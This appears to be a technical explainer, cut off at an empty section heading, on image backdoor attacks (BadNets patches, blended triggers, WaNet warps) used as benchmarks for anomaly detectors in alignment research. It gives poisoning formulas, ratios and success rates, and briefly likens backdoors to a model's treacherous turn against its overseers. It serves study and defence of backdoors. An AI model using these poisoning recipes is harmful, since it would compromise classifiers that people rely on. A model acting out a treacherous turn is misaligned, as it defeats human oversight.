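# Blended, Warped and Sample-Specific Triggers in Image Backdoor Benchmarks

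## What is an image backdoor, and why are anomaly detectors tested on it?

An image backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The classifier works about as well on ordinary pictures as one without a backdoor, but when a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose beforehand, called the target label. The trigger can be an obvious mark, such as a white square in a corner, or a change to the whole picture that is too faint for a person to notice.

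Deep learning researchers first studied backdoors as a security problem. Training a large network is expensive, so many people hire an outside company to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that either practice lets an attacker insert a backdoor that the usual accuracy check cannot reveal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, later began using backdoored models to test anomaly detectors. These detectors are meant to flag when a model reaches an answer through an abnormal internal process, and researchers can make a backdoored classifier do this whenever they need a test case.

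### How poisoned data installs a backdoor

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a chain of layers that each do simple arithmetic. The picture enters as a list of pixel values, $a_0 = x$, and layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of $a_i$ are the layer's activations. A final step converts the last activations into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction. Training uses pictures with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The network therefore tends to learn to use anything in a picture that helps predict its label, sensible or not, and a backdoor exploits this.

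To poison a training set, Gu and colleagues copied a random fraction of its images, added the trigger to each copy and gave the copies the attacker's target label. They then trained the network on the original images and the poisoned copies together. Each copy differs from its original only in the trigger and the label, so the easiest way for the network to fit both is to associate the trigger with the target label.

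Their first trials used MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the lower right corner, which is dark in every ordinary picture. They trained one network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The networks failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of triggered digits. A network without a backdoor was right on 99.5% of clean digits. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, so a customer who tests one on clean pictures sees nothing wrong.

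Gu and colleagues then tested backdoors on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

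One can picture a backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. The attacker cannot deliver two networks, because the customer has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to train the trigger detector into the same weights. Gu and colleagues found part of this detector in a traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture with small filters) became active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

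The attack that benchmarks now call BadNets is a standardised version of this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, specify a pure white 3 × 3 pixel square in the lower right corner, and class 0 as the target label for every picture. In CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small colour photographs, class 0 is "airplane", so a picture of a frog with the white square in the corner is labelled "airplane". The square covers 9 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, and a trigger confined to a small region like this is called a patch trigger.

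### How to measure the attack

The poisoning ratio is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, write it as $r = |D_b|/|D|$, where $D_b$ is the set of poisoned pictures and $D$ is the whole training set. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, attacks and defences, covers ratios from 0.1% to 10%, which is 50 to 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

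Experimenters do not always use the same poisoning ratio when they compare triggers. *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, used a ratio of 0.3%, or 150 images, for the patch attack and 5% for the warping attack. A difference in detection between two such models may come from the trigger or from the number of poisoned examples.

Two further numbers describe the finished model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test pictures that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The two need to be read together. A CIFAR-10 model that labelled every picture "airplane" would have an ASR of 100% for that target, but its clean accuracy would be 10%, too low for anyone to deploy it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only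 about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

Four datasets recur in this literature. The last column below gives the clean accuracy that *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports for PreAct-ResNet18, a mid-sized convolutional network, after normal training.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training / test pictures | Size in pixels | Clean accuracy |
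|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday things, in finer classes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 70.97% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32 × 32 | 98.11% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Varied objects and animals | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 57.81% |

Backdoor defences are often tested on easy datasets whose images are tiny by present standards. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% were evaluated on ImageNet-1K, which contains more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

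### Flagging a picture and judging a model

A defender may want to detect whether an input image contains a trigger or whether the model has a backdoor at all, which are separate tasks. For the first, a detector receives the model and the image and must determine whether the image activates the backdoor. For the second, it receives only the model, without a triggered image, and may also have to reconstruct the trigger.

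The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, expects flagging to be "radically easier", since the detector is given the attack and only has to recognise it. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, also considers flagging more tractable, and arguably sufficient. It could be enough because an operator who catches a triggered image on arrival can withhold the model's answer without learning what the trigger looks like in general. However, it doesn't help someone decide whether to install a downloaded model.

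To flag triggered images, the detector usually gets a trusted set, a small collection of clean inputs on which the defender knows the model works normally. It gets no images labeled as triggered, because a defender in practice would not have them and the task would become ordinary supervised learning.

A common method is to run the trusted set through the model, record the activations and measure how far a new picture's activations are from the recorded ones. For example, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) computed the mean and covariance of the trusted activations in each layer. They then scored new inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean adjusted for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. Such a method can work only to the extent that triggered and clean inputs differ in their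 activations (their separability).

The detector gives each picture a suspicion score. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random triggered picture scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three clean pictures score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two triggered pictures score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one triggered and one clean picture, the triggered picture scores higher in all but one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

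AUROC needs no cut-off between "suspicious" and "fine", which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but also makes them look a little better than they would in use. In the example, any cut-off low enough to catch both triggered pictures also flags one clean picture in three. Someone who deploys a detector has to choose a cut-off, for example the score that only 5% of the trusted set exceeds, and accept that the detector will miss some triggered pictures and flag some clean ones.

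### Normal and abnormal reasons

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described the wider problem in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model may predict a view of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted views are identical, so inspecting the output cannot distinguish the two cases. Christiano and Xu propose using cases without tampering to find the reason the diamond normally appears, then testing whether that reason still explains the prediction on each new input.

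Detecting backdoors is one case of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. A blurred, badly lit frog is an unusual picture, but the network may process it just as it processes other frogs. If a sharp, typical picture of a frog has nine white pixels in the corner, it still looks fairly normal, but a backdoored network processes it differently from any clean frog. Jenner concedes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and that experimenters rely on intuitively clear cases.

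Backdoors are about the clearest test case available for anomaly detectors. The experimenter put the abnormal process into the network, so they know which pictures set it off and can switch it on or off by adding or removing the trigger. The network also often gives the same output for normal reasons. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrate this with the answer "airplane", which a backdoored network can reach from the features of a real airplane or from a checkerboard trigger. Because the right verdict on every picture is known, researchers can compute a detector's AUROC. The Alignment Research Center adds that backdoors are easy to create even in very small models.

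The connection to alignment is an analogy. Jenner compares a triggered backdoor to a treacherous turn, in which a model performs well in training, then acts against its overseers once it expects to succeed. Both are very rare or absent in training, and even one failure in use may be too many. But a poisoned training set contains explicit examples of the bad behaviour, whereas the worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without having been trained on such examples. Christiano and Xu likewise call backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions they ultimately care about. A detector that fails on backdoors probably has a basic flaw, but success is weaker evidence that it would work on models nobody has deliberately poisoned.

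### Why the choice of trigger matters

Suppose a detector catches every picture with the white square. It may be detecting that the network reached "airplane" by an unusual route, or it may be responding to something specific to small bright squares, such as a burst of activity at one spot in the corner, which a harmless sticker might also cause. The AUROC would be the same in both cases. Testing the detector on other kinds of triggers is the obvious way to find out whether it detects abnormal processing or only patches.

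Something similar has happened with language models. Johnston and colleagues worked with "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the original data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal prompt contained "Bob", so a detector could score well just by checking the name. The researchers replaced the pair with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted set. On one of the two models, the scores of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many other datasets, so part of the earlier success had apparently come from recognizing the names.

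Image research runs the same risk. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations of defences use simple, visible patches, although the two most common attacks are BadNets and the blended attack, which covers the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that triggers have long included more than fixed patches, which weakens any defence that relies on triggers having a particular form.

Benchmarks often use three alternatives to the patch. A blended trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, that the attacker mixes faintly into the picture by weighted averaging. WaNet, short for "warping-based poisoned networks", applies the same slight geometric warp to every picture. ISSBA, the "invisible sample-specific backdoor attack" (SSBA in BackdoorBench), uses a neural network to hide a short message in each picture as faint noise that differs from picture to picture.

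Blended, WaNet and ISSBA triggers all alter pixels over the whole picture, so "spread-out triggers" is a convenient common name. They should defeat any detector that depends on finding a small altered region. A detector that depends on the same pixel pattern recurring across pictures might still cope with blending, but it should struggle with WaNet and ISSBA, whose pixel changes depend on the original picture.

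## How does a blended trigger spread over the whole image?

To make a blended trigger, the attacker takes a weighted average of two pictures: a clean picture $x$ and a fixed pattern $t$ of the same size. At every pixel, the triggered picture $x'$ has the value

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t,$$

where the blend ratio $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A ratio of 0 leaves the picture as it was, and a ratio of 1 replaces it with the pattern.

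Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the blend ratio is 0.2 and the pattern is white at some point. A dark pixel of 55 there becomes 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 255 = 95, so it brightens by 40 levels. A light pixel of 205 becomes 215, so it brightens by only 10. In general, blending a pixel value $x$ with a pattern value $t$ at ratio $\alpha$ changes the pixel by $\alpha(t - x)$. This change depends on the picture as well as the pattern, and its size never exceeds $255\alpha$, or 51 levels here. The term $\alpha t$, though, is the same in every triggered picture, so the network can learn to associate it with the target label.

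### Attacking a face recognition system

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* as an attack on face recognition. They assumed a weak attacker, such as an employee who can slip some pictures into the training data but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data. The attacker wants the system to recognise any face with the pattern blended into it as one particular person, such as a colleague with access to a restricted area.

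Chen and colleagues used a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people from YouTube. Without poisoning, a nine-layer network called DeepID identified 97.83% of the test faces. The researchers tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. For each attack, they blended one pattern into between 115 and 1,154 faces, labelled these as the target person and added them to the training data. They counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

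The blend ratio need not be the same in training and in use. People may look through the training data, so a careful attacker keeps the pattern faint there. Once the system is running, the attacker can blend the pattern more strongly into the pictures submitted to it, which makes the backdoor more likely to work. Some of the results were:

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned pictures | Blend ratio at test time | ASR |
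|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 0.1 | 37.26% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 0.2 | 83.00% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 230 | 0.2 | 95.70% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 0.2 | 53.74% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 0.5 | 97.43% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 0.2 | 93.15% |

A blend ratio of 0.02 changes no pixel by more than about 5 levels, yet 115 such pictures, roughly one in 5,000, were enough for an ASR of 83%. When Chen and colleagues submitted the pattern by itself, the networks always gave the target label, and they never gave it for a different pattern. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned pictures and fell no lower than 95.59% with 1,154.

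They also attacked VGG-Face. Its first 37 layers had already been trained on clean faces, and only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. The cartoon, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test time, now needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach an ASR of 92.70%. The noise, blended at 0.2 and 0.5, needed only 11 to reach 99.86%. Since the poisoned pictures could not alter the first 37 layers, those layers must already have responded distinctively to the noise without being trained to.

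Wu and colleagues later varied both ratios between 0.01 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Stronger triggers at test time again gave a higher ASR, and networks that had successfully learned from a faint trigger were the most robust to changes in the ratio.

How visible the trigger is depends on the pattern. At a ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty as a watermark, while the noise was hard to notice. BackdoorBench uses the cartoon at this same ratio, yet Wu and colleagues classify the blended attack as invisible, so they seem to mean little more than that it is less conspicuous than a white square.

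A blended trigger alters every pixel, so the attacker has to edit the digital file before the classifier receives it, whereas a Post-it note can go on a real stop sign. Chen and colleagues considered this a serious limitation of blending and also tested triggers that a person could wear, such as glasses.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

In a 32 × 32 image where every pixel has a grey value of 127, a white 3 × 3 patch raises 9 of the 1,024 pixels by 128 levels and leaves the other 1,015 unchanged. A blended trigger changes the whole image. If its pattern is 80 levels lighter than the grey at some pixels and 80 levels darker at the rest, blending it in with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes every pixel by 0.1 × 80 = 8 levels.

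A common measure of the total change is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\text{patch: } \sqrt{9 \times 128^2} = 384, \qquad \text{blend: } \sqrt{1024 \times 8^2} = 256.$$

The blend changes any pixel by at most 8 levels, a sixteenth of the patch's maximum of 128, but its total change is two-thirds of the patch's. With a ratio of 0.2, every pixel would change by 16 levels, and the total of 512 would exceed the patch's. A blended trigger is therefore faint at each pixel but not necessarily small overall.

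A network can detect such a faint pattern because it can combine evidence from many pixels. Suppose the pattern is random noise, and a simple detector subtracts the average brightness from both the pattern and the picture, multiplies them pixel by pixel and adds up the products. On a clean picture with $n$ pixels, positive and negative products largely cancel, leaving a sum whose typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Blending adds an amount proportional to $\alpha n$, because the noise multiplied by itself is never negative. If the pattern and the picture vary by similar amounts, the added signal is about $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ times the usual fluctuation. For $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 3.2 times with 1,024 pixels but only 0.3 times with 9. A convolutional network doesn't compute exactly this sum, but it is subject to the same trade-off, so the larger the area a trigger covers, the fainter it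 can be.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that area matters when they blended pictures of glasses onto faces. Their formula for this can be written with a mask $m$, which is 1 where the glasses cover the face and 0 elsewhere:

$$x' = (1-\alpha m)x + \alpha m t.$$

Chen and colleagues used a blend ratio of 0.2 in training and 1 at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the attack success rate was above 90% for medium or large purple sunglasses but only 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses. They suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the area around the eyes, although the two pairs also differ in colour and shape.

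A large trigger may also be easier to learn in ordinary training. In most attacks Wu and colleagues examined, networks learned the poisoned pictures faster than the clean ones, but with the white square they sometimes learned them more slowly. Wu and colleagues think the square is too small to survive augmentation, which randomly alters each picture during training, for example by cropping it. In their 2022 supplement, they also report that ASR was most stable across datasets for the blended attack and least stable for the patch attack.

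In the grey picture, one 3 × 3 window contains the patch's entire change, but any window of that size contains at most 9/1,024 (under 1%) of the blend's squared change. This is a problem for tools such as Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers and, according to Wu and colleagues, flags a model if it finds a small one.

Although blending changes pixels across the whole image, the network may not learn to use the whole pattern. If it responds mainly to the outline of Hello Kitty's head, part of the pattern might be enough to activate the backdoor. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) find poisoned training pictures by learning a mask over the image. They hypothesise that with blended and warped triggers, the mask selects the "effective part" of the trigger. A search for small regions could then succeed against a blended trigger, depending on how the network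 learned it.

### Different triggers called "Blended"

The masked formula covers both patches and blends. A mask over the whole image with a ratio below 1 gives a blended trigger, and a small mask with a ratio of 1 gives an ordinary patch. A small mask with a low ratio gives a faint patch, which some researchers also call "Blended".

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ISSBA, compared it with a "Blended Attack" whose trigger is a patch trigger in this report's terms. The trigger was a 20 × 20 white square with a cross-line, in the lower right corner of a 224 × 224 picture. It covered 0.8% of the picture, about the same share as the 3 × 3 square covers in CIFAR-10. The square's "transparency" was set to 10%, which could mean either nearly opaque or nearly see-through. On ImageNet pictures the largest pixel change was about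 23 levels, compared with 236 for the same square at full strength, so the square's weight was 0.1 and it was nearly see-through.

Pal and colleagues use "Blend" for a random pattern $t$ mixed into the whole picture $x$, with $x' = 0.8x + 0.2t$. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues use the same ratio but with Hello Kitty as the pattern.

| Source | Pattern | Area | Weight of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
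| Chen and colleagues | Hello Kitty or noise | Whole picture | 0.02 to 0.2 in training, 0.1 to 0.5 at test time |
| Wu and colleagues (BackdoorBench) | Hello Kitty | Whole picture | 0.2 |
| Pal and colleagues | Noise | Whole picture | 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | White square with a cross-line | 0.8% of the picture | 0.1 |

Detection scores for these triggers cannot be pooled, because triggers with the same name can differ enough that a detector catches one and misses another. When Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, for example, it reconstructed something resembling the faint square. That is evidence about faint patches. Averaging it with results for a full-size cartoon would make the tool look partly effective against spread-out triggers even if it never caught one.

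Even when the pattern covers the whole picture, details of the attack can greatly affect detection. Pal and colleagues also tested "AdapBlend", which divides Hello Kitty into 16 pieces and uses only half of them in training. Half of the pictures with these pieces keep their correct labels, which makes the triggered pictures harder to separate from clean ones. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on ordinary "Blend" but 0.138 on AdapBlend, far worse than chance. The poisoning ratio was also lower, at 0.3% for AdapBlend and 10% for Blend, so the change in the trigger cannot fully explain the drop.

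The blend ratio at test time can also affect a comparison. With 577 noise-poisoned pictures and a training ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.80% at a test ratio of 0.1, 75.02% at 0.2 and 99.97% at 0.5. At the lowest ratio, most pictures with the trigger did not produce the attacker's answer, so a detector that looks for abnormal processing might reasonably classify many of them as normal. This would lower its AUROC if every picture with the trigger is counted as positive.

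A result for BackdoorBench's standard "Blended" attack therefore comes from blending in a Hello Kitty image at a ratio of 0.2, but users can change these settings. The code documentation, *attack.Blended*, lists separate blend ratios for training and test images and a setting for the trigger image. Anyone comparing two "Blended" scores needs to check all three settings and the poisoning ratio.

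## How does WaNet turn a slight warp into a trigger?

WaNet shifts a picture's own content by a fraction of a pixel instead of adding a pattern to it. The direction and size of the shift vary smoothly across the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021) chose this trigger in *WaNet* because neural networks easily detect small geometric distortions that people are bad at noticing, whereas people readily spot something that does not belong in a picture.

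Nguyen and Tran use an elastic warp, which stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others. A slight rotation or change of perspective would be simpler, but it would make a poor trigger. Photographs of the same object from different viewpoints already differ in these ways, so an ordinary picture could look just like a triggered one.

### Making the warp

The attacker creates one warping field $M$ and applies it to every triggered image during and after training. The field contains a horizontal and a vertical offset for each pixel.

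To make the field, the attacker lays a grid of $k \times k$ evenly spaced control points over the picture and draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point. Dividing all these numbers by their mean absolute value and multiplying them by a strength $s$ gives the offsets at the control points:

$$P = \psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s, \qquad \psi(A) = \frac{A}{\frac{1}{\text{size}(A)}\sum_{a_i \in A}|a_i|}.$$

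Here $\text{size}(A)$ is the number of entries in $A$. The division makes the average absolute value of the offsets exactly $s$, whatever random numbers are drawn.

Bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the control points, then supplies offsets for all the pixels in between. A clipping function $\phi$ shortens any offset that would reach outside the picture, since sampling from there could leave a suspicious black edge. If $\uparrow$ stands for the interpolation, the whole field is

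$$M = \phi(\uparrow P).$$

All that remains is to resample the picture. The new value at a position $p$ is the old value at a nearby position:

$$x'(p) = x(p + M(p)).$$

The nearby position usually falls between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, a method called bilinear interpolation.

### How far the pixels move

Nguyen and Tran use $k = 4$, which gives 16 control points and 32 random numbers, and $s = 0.5$. Read literally, the formula moves each control point by an average of half a pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically.

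Their released code produces a smaller shift. It relies on a resampling function in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, that measures positions from −1 at the centre of the first pixel to 1 at the centre of the last. In a picture 32 pixels wide, those centres are 31 pixels apart, so one unit equals 15.5 pixels. The code divides the offsets by the picture's height, 32, before adding them to the positions. The average offset in each direction is therefore

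$$\frac{0.5}{32} \times 15.5 \approx 0.24 \text{ pixels}.$$

Dividing by 16 instead would have given about half a pixel, as in the formula. Random numbers between −1 and 1 have an average size of about 0.5, so the largest offsets at the control points are about twice the average. Even these largest offsets in the code move the picture by only about half a pixel in either direction.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, its right-hand neighbour has a value of 200, and the field samples 0.24 pixels to the right. The new value is 0.76 × 100 + 0.24 × 200 = 124. If the neighbour were also 100, the pixel would not change at all. For small offsets, the change is roughly

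$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot M(p),$$

where $\nabla x(p)$ measures how steeply the brightness changes around $p$. The warp thus alters edges and textures but leaves a cloudless sky almost untouched. Unlike pictures with a blended trigger, warped pictures have no pixel pattern in common, only the offsets.

Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible when $k$ was below 6 and $s$ below 0.75. But if either setting is too small, the attack weakens because the warped pictures look like clean pictures with wrong labels. They are a small minority, so the network treats them as labelling mistakes. As Nguyen and Tran increased either setting on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose and then stayed near 100%.

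### Why WaNet needs a noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, on clean pictures mixed with warped pictures that had the target label. Clean accuracy and ASR were both high, but the networks apparently had not learned the warp.

The evidence came from Neural Cleanse, the tool that reconstructs possible triggers. On CIFAR-10, it searched for a small pixel pattern that would make the network classify images as "airplane". The pattern it found for a clean network was large and shaped roughly like an airplane. For the WaNet network, it found only a few scattered points, and this unusually small pattern exposed the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had memorised "pixel-wise artifacts" from the warp.

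The WaNet paper does not specify what the artefacts were, but blur is one candidate. Bilinear interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels most evenly when the offset is half a pixel and leaves them unmixed when it is zero. A fixed warp therefore blurs the same places in every picture, and a network might learn to recognise those places without learning anything about geometry.

To prevent such shortcuts, Nguyen and Tran added a third kind of training picture. For each clean picture $x$ with label $y$, training now selects one of three modes at random:

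$$(x, y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\; y) & \text{clean mode, probability } 0.7 \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M),\; c(y)) & \text{attack mode, probability } 0.1 \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M + \text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(h,w,2)),\; y) & \text{noise mode, probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the resampling step, $c(y)$ is the label the attacker wants, and $h$ and $w$ are the picture's height and width. In one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, about 35,000 stay clean, 5,000 receive the trigger warp, and 10,000 receive the trigger warp plus random noise but keep their correct labels.

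Nguyen and Tran describe this noise as Gaussian, which would mean many small values and a few large ones, but their equation and the released code that tests the networks both draw it uniformly between −1 and 1. The code scales the noise to an average of 0.24 pixels in each direction, the same as the warp. Unlike the smooth warp, the noise is independent at every pixel, so neighbouring pixels move in different directions.

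Noise-mode images go through the same kind of resampling as triggered ones, so general traces of resampling no longer predict the target label. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged networks trained with this mode on MNIST, GTSRB or CIFAR-10, and the patterns it produced for them resembled those for clean networks.

It is less certain that the networks learned this particular warp. Every noise-mode picture contains the trigger warp, and only the added jitter distinguishes it from an attack-mode picture. A network could therefore fit all three modes by treating any smooth warp as the trigger and any jittery one as harmless. The released code would not detect this, because it tests the network on the same mixture of trigger warp and jitter. Testing the network on other smooth warps would show whether they also activate the backdoor. Wu and colleagues describe WaNet's training as ensuring that only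 the chosen warp does so, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

### How well the attack works

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on four datasets, including CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They divided CelebA into eight classes according to make-up, smiling and whether the mouth was slightly open. In the main experiments, every triggered picture had the same target label. They also tried an "all-to-all" attack, in which the target is the class after the correct one, so the network should label a triggered picture from class 3 as class 4. "Noise accuracy" below is the share of noise-mode test pictures that the network classified correctly.

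| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Noise accuracy | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 99.44% | 95.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 94.43% | 93.36% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 99.39% | 98.31% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.73% | 78.58% |

The clean accuracy of 94.15% on CIFAR-10 is about what the same architecture achieves without a backdoor. The released code computes the ASR over all test images, including real airplanes, which the network should classify as "airplane" anyway. Because the ASR is so high, excluding these images would lower it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

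The all-to-all attack has a lower ASR, especially on CelebA. Most of the difference probably has little to do with the warp, because the network has to recognise the correct class before it can answer with the next one. The all-to-all ASR is within about 1.1 percentage points of clean accuracy on three of the four datasets, and the gap is 3.5 points on MNIST.

These results varied little with the choice of warp. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different random warping field, and the ASR averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21 points.

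The trigger also still worked after being photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the triggered ones. An attacker could therefore use WaNet against a system that views a screen through a camera, but would still have to edit the picture digitally first, as with blending.

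### Can people see it?

To test how visible the trigger is, Nguyen and Tran made triggered copies of 25 traffic-sign pictures from GTSRB. They explained the attack to 40 people, showed them the originals and copies mixed together, and asked whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. They did the same for four earlier kinds of trigger, collecting 2,000 answers for each kind: the patch, the blended trigger, SIG (which overlays faint wave-like stripes) and ReFool (which imitates a reflection in glass).

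| Trigger | Wrong answers on triggered pictures | Wrong answers on clean pictures | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet fooled people far more often than any of the other attacks, but the word "imperceptible" in the paper's full title is too strong. Participants identified 61.4% of the warped pictures as fakes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike someone casually checking a dataset, they had the advantage of knowing what to look for and having the original of every fake in the same set.

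Traffic signs may also make the warp easier to see. In the two examples participants caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and the straight edge of another sign curved slightly. Viewers don't expect a frog to have a perfectly regular outline, so the same warp might be harder to notice in CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Tran did not run the human test on other datasets.

### WaNet by data poisoning alone

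Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the network and delivers it to a customer. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that researchers evaluating backdoors most often assume a weaker attacker, who can alter and mislabel training data but cannot control the training. Researchers who use WaNet under this assumption have to adapt it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, point out that WaNet changes only the training pictures and leaves the loss, training schedule and architecture unchanged. An attacker could therefore prepare the warped and noisy pictures in advance and supply them in a dataset. With the original settings and a poisoning ratio of 5%, Huang and colleagues obtained an attack success rate of 98.64% on CIFAR-10. The poisoning ratio understates how many pictures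 the attacker has to alter, because with a noise probability of 0.2, a further fifth of them are given a noisy warp but keep their correct labels.

The same settings failed on larger pictures. Huang and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes and about 39,000 training pictures, each 224 × 224 pixels. They switched off noise mode, doubled the strength to $s = 1$ and tried different grid sizes:

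| Grid size $k$ | 4 | 32 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 6.87% | 14.98% | 91.69% | 96.22% |

The grid size mattered more than the warping strength. With $k = 224$, the attack reached an ASR of 80.06% even at $s = 0.4$, which is below the original strength. At the same grid size and $s = 1$, turning on noise mode reduced the ASR from 96.22% to 31.72%. Huang and colleagues therefore chose $k = 224$, $s = 1$ and no noise mode. These settings also gave an ASR of 98.75% on a set of face photographs.

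The original settings may have failed because of how the warp scales. If Huang and colleagues kept the scaling in the released code, $s = 0.5$ moves the content by about a quarter of a pixel whatever the picture's size, which is about 1/130 of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 1/900 of the width of a 224-pixel one. The control points of a 4 × 4 grid are about 75 pixels apart in the larger picture and about 10 apart in CIFAR-10. All the pixels in a small window of the larger picture therefore move by almost the same amount, so the window looks unwarped.

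Setting $k = 224$ solves this problem by giving every pixel its own control point, but it removes the smoothness that Nguyen and Tran wanted. Neighbouring pixels move independently, so the trigger is a fixed jitter instead of an elastic warp. It resembles the noise that networks learn to ignore in the original training, except that it is the same in every triggered picture. This may be why noise mode did so much damage here. The network had to give the target label to pictures with the fixed jitter and the correct label to pictures with that jitter plus extra jitter.

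### Different attacks called "WaNet"

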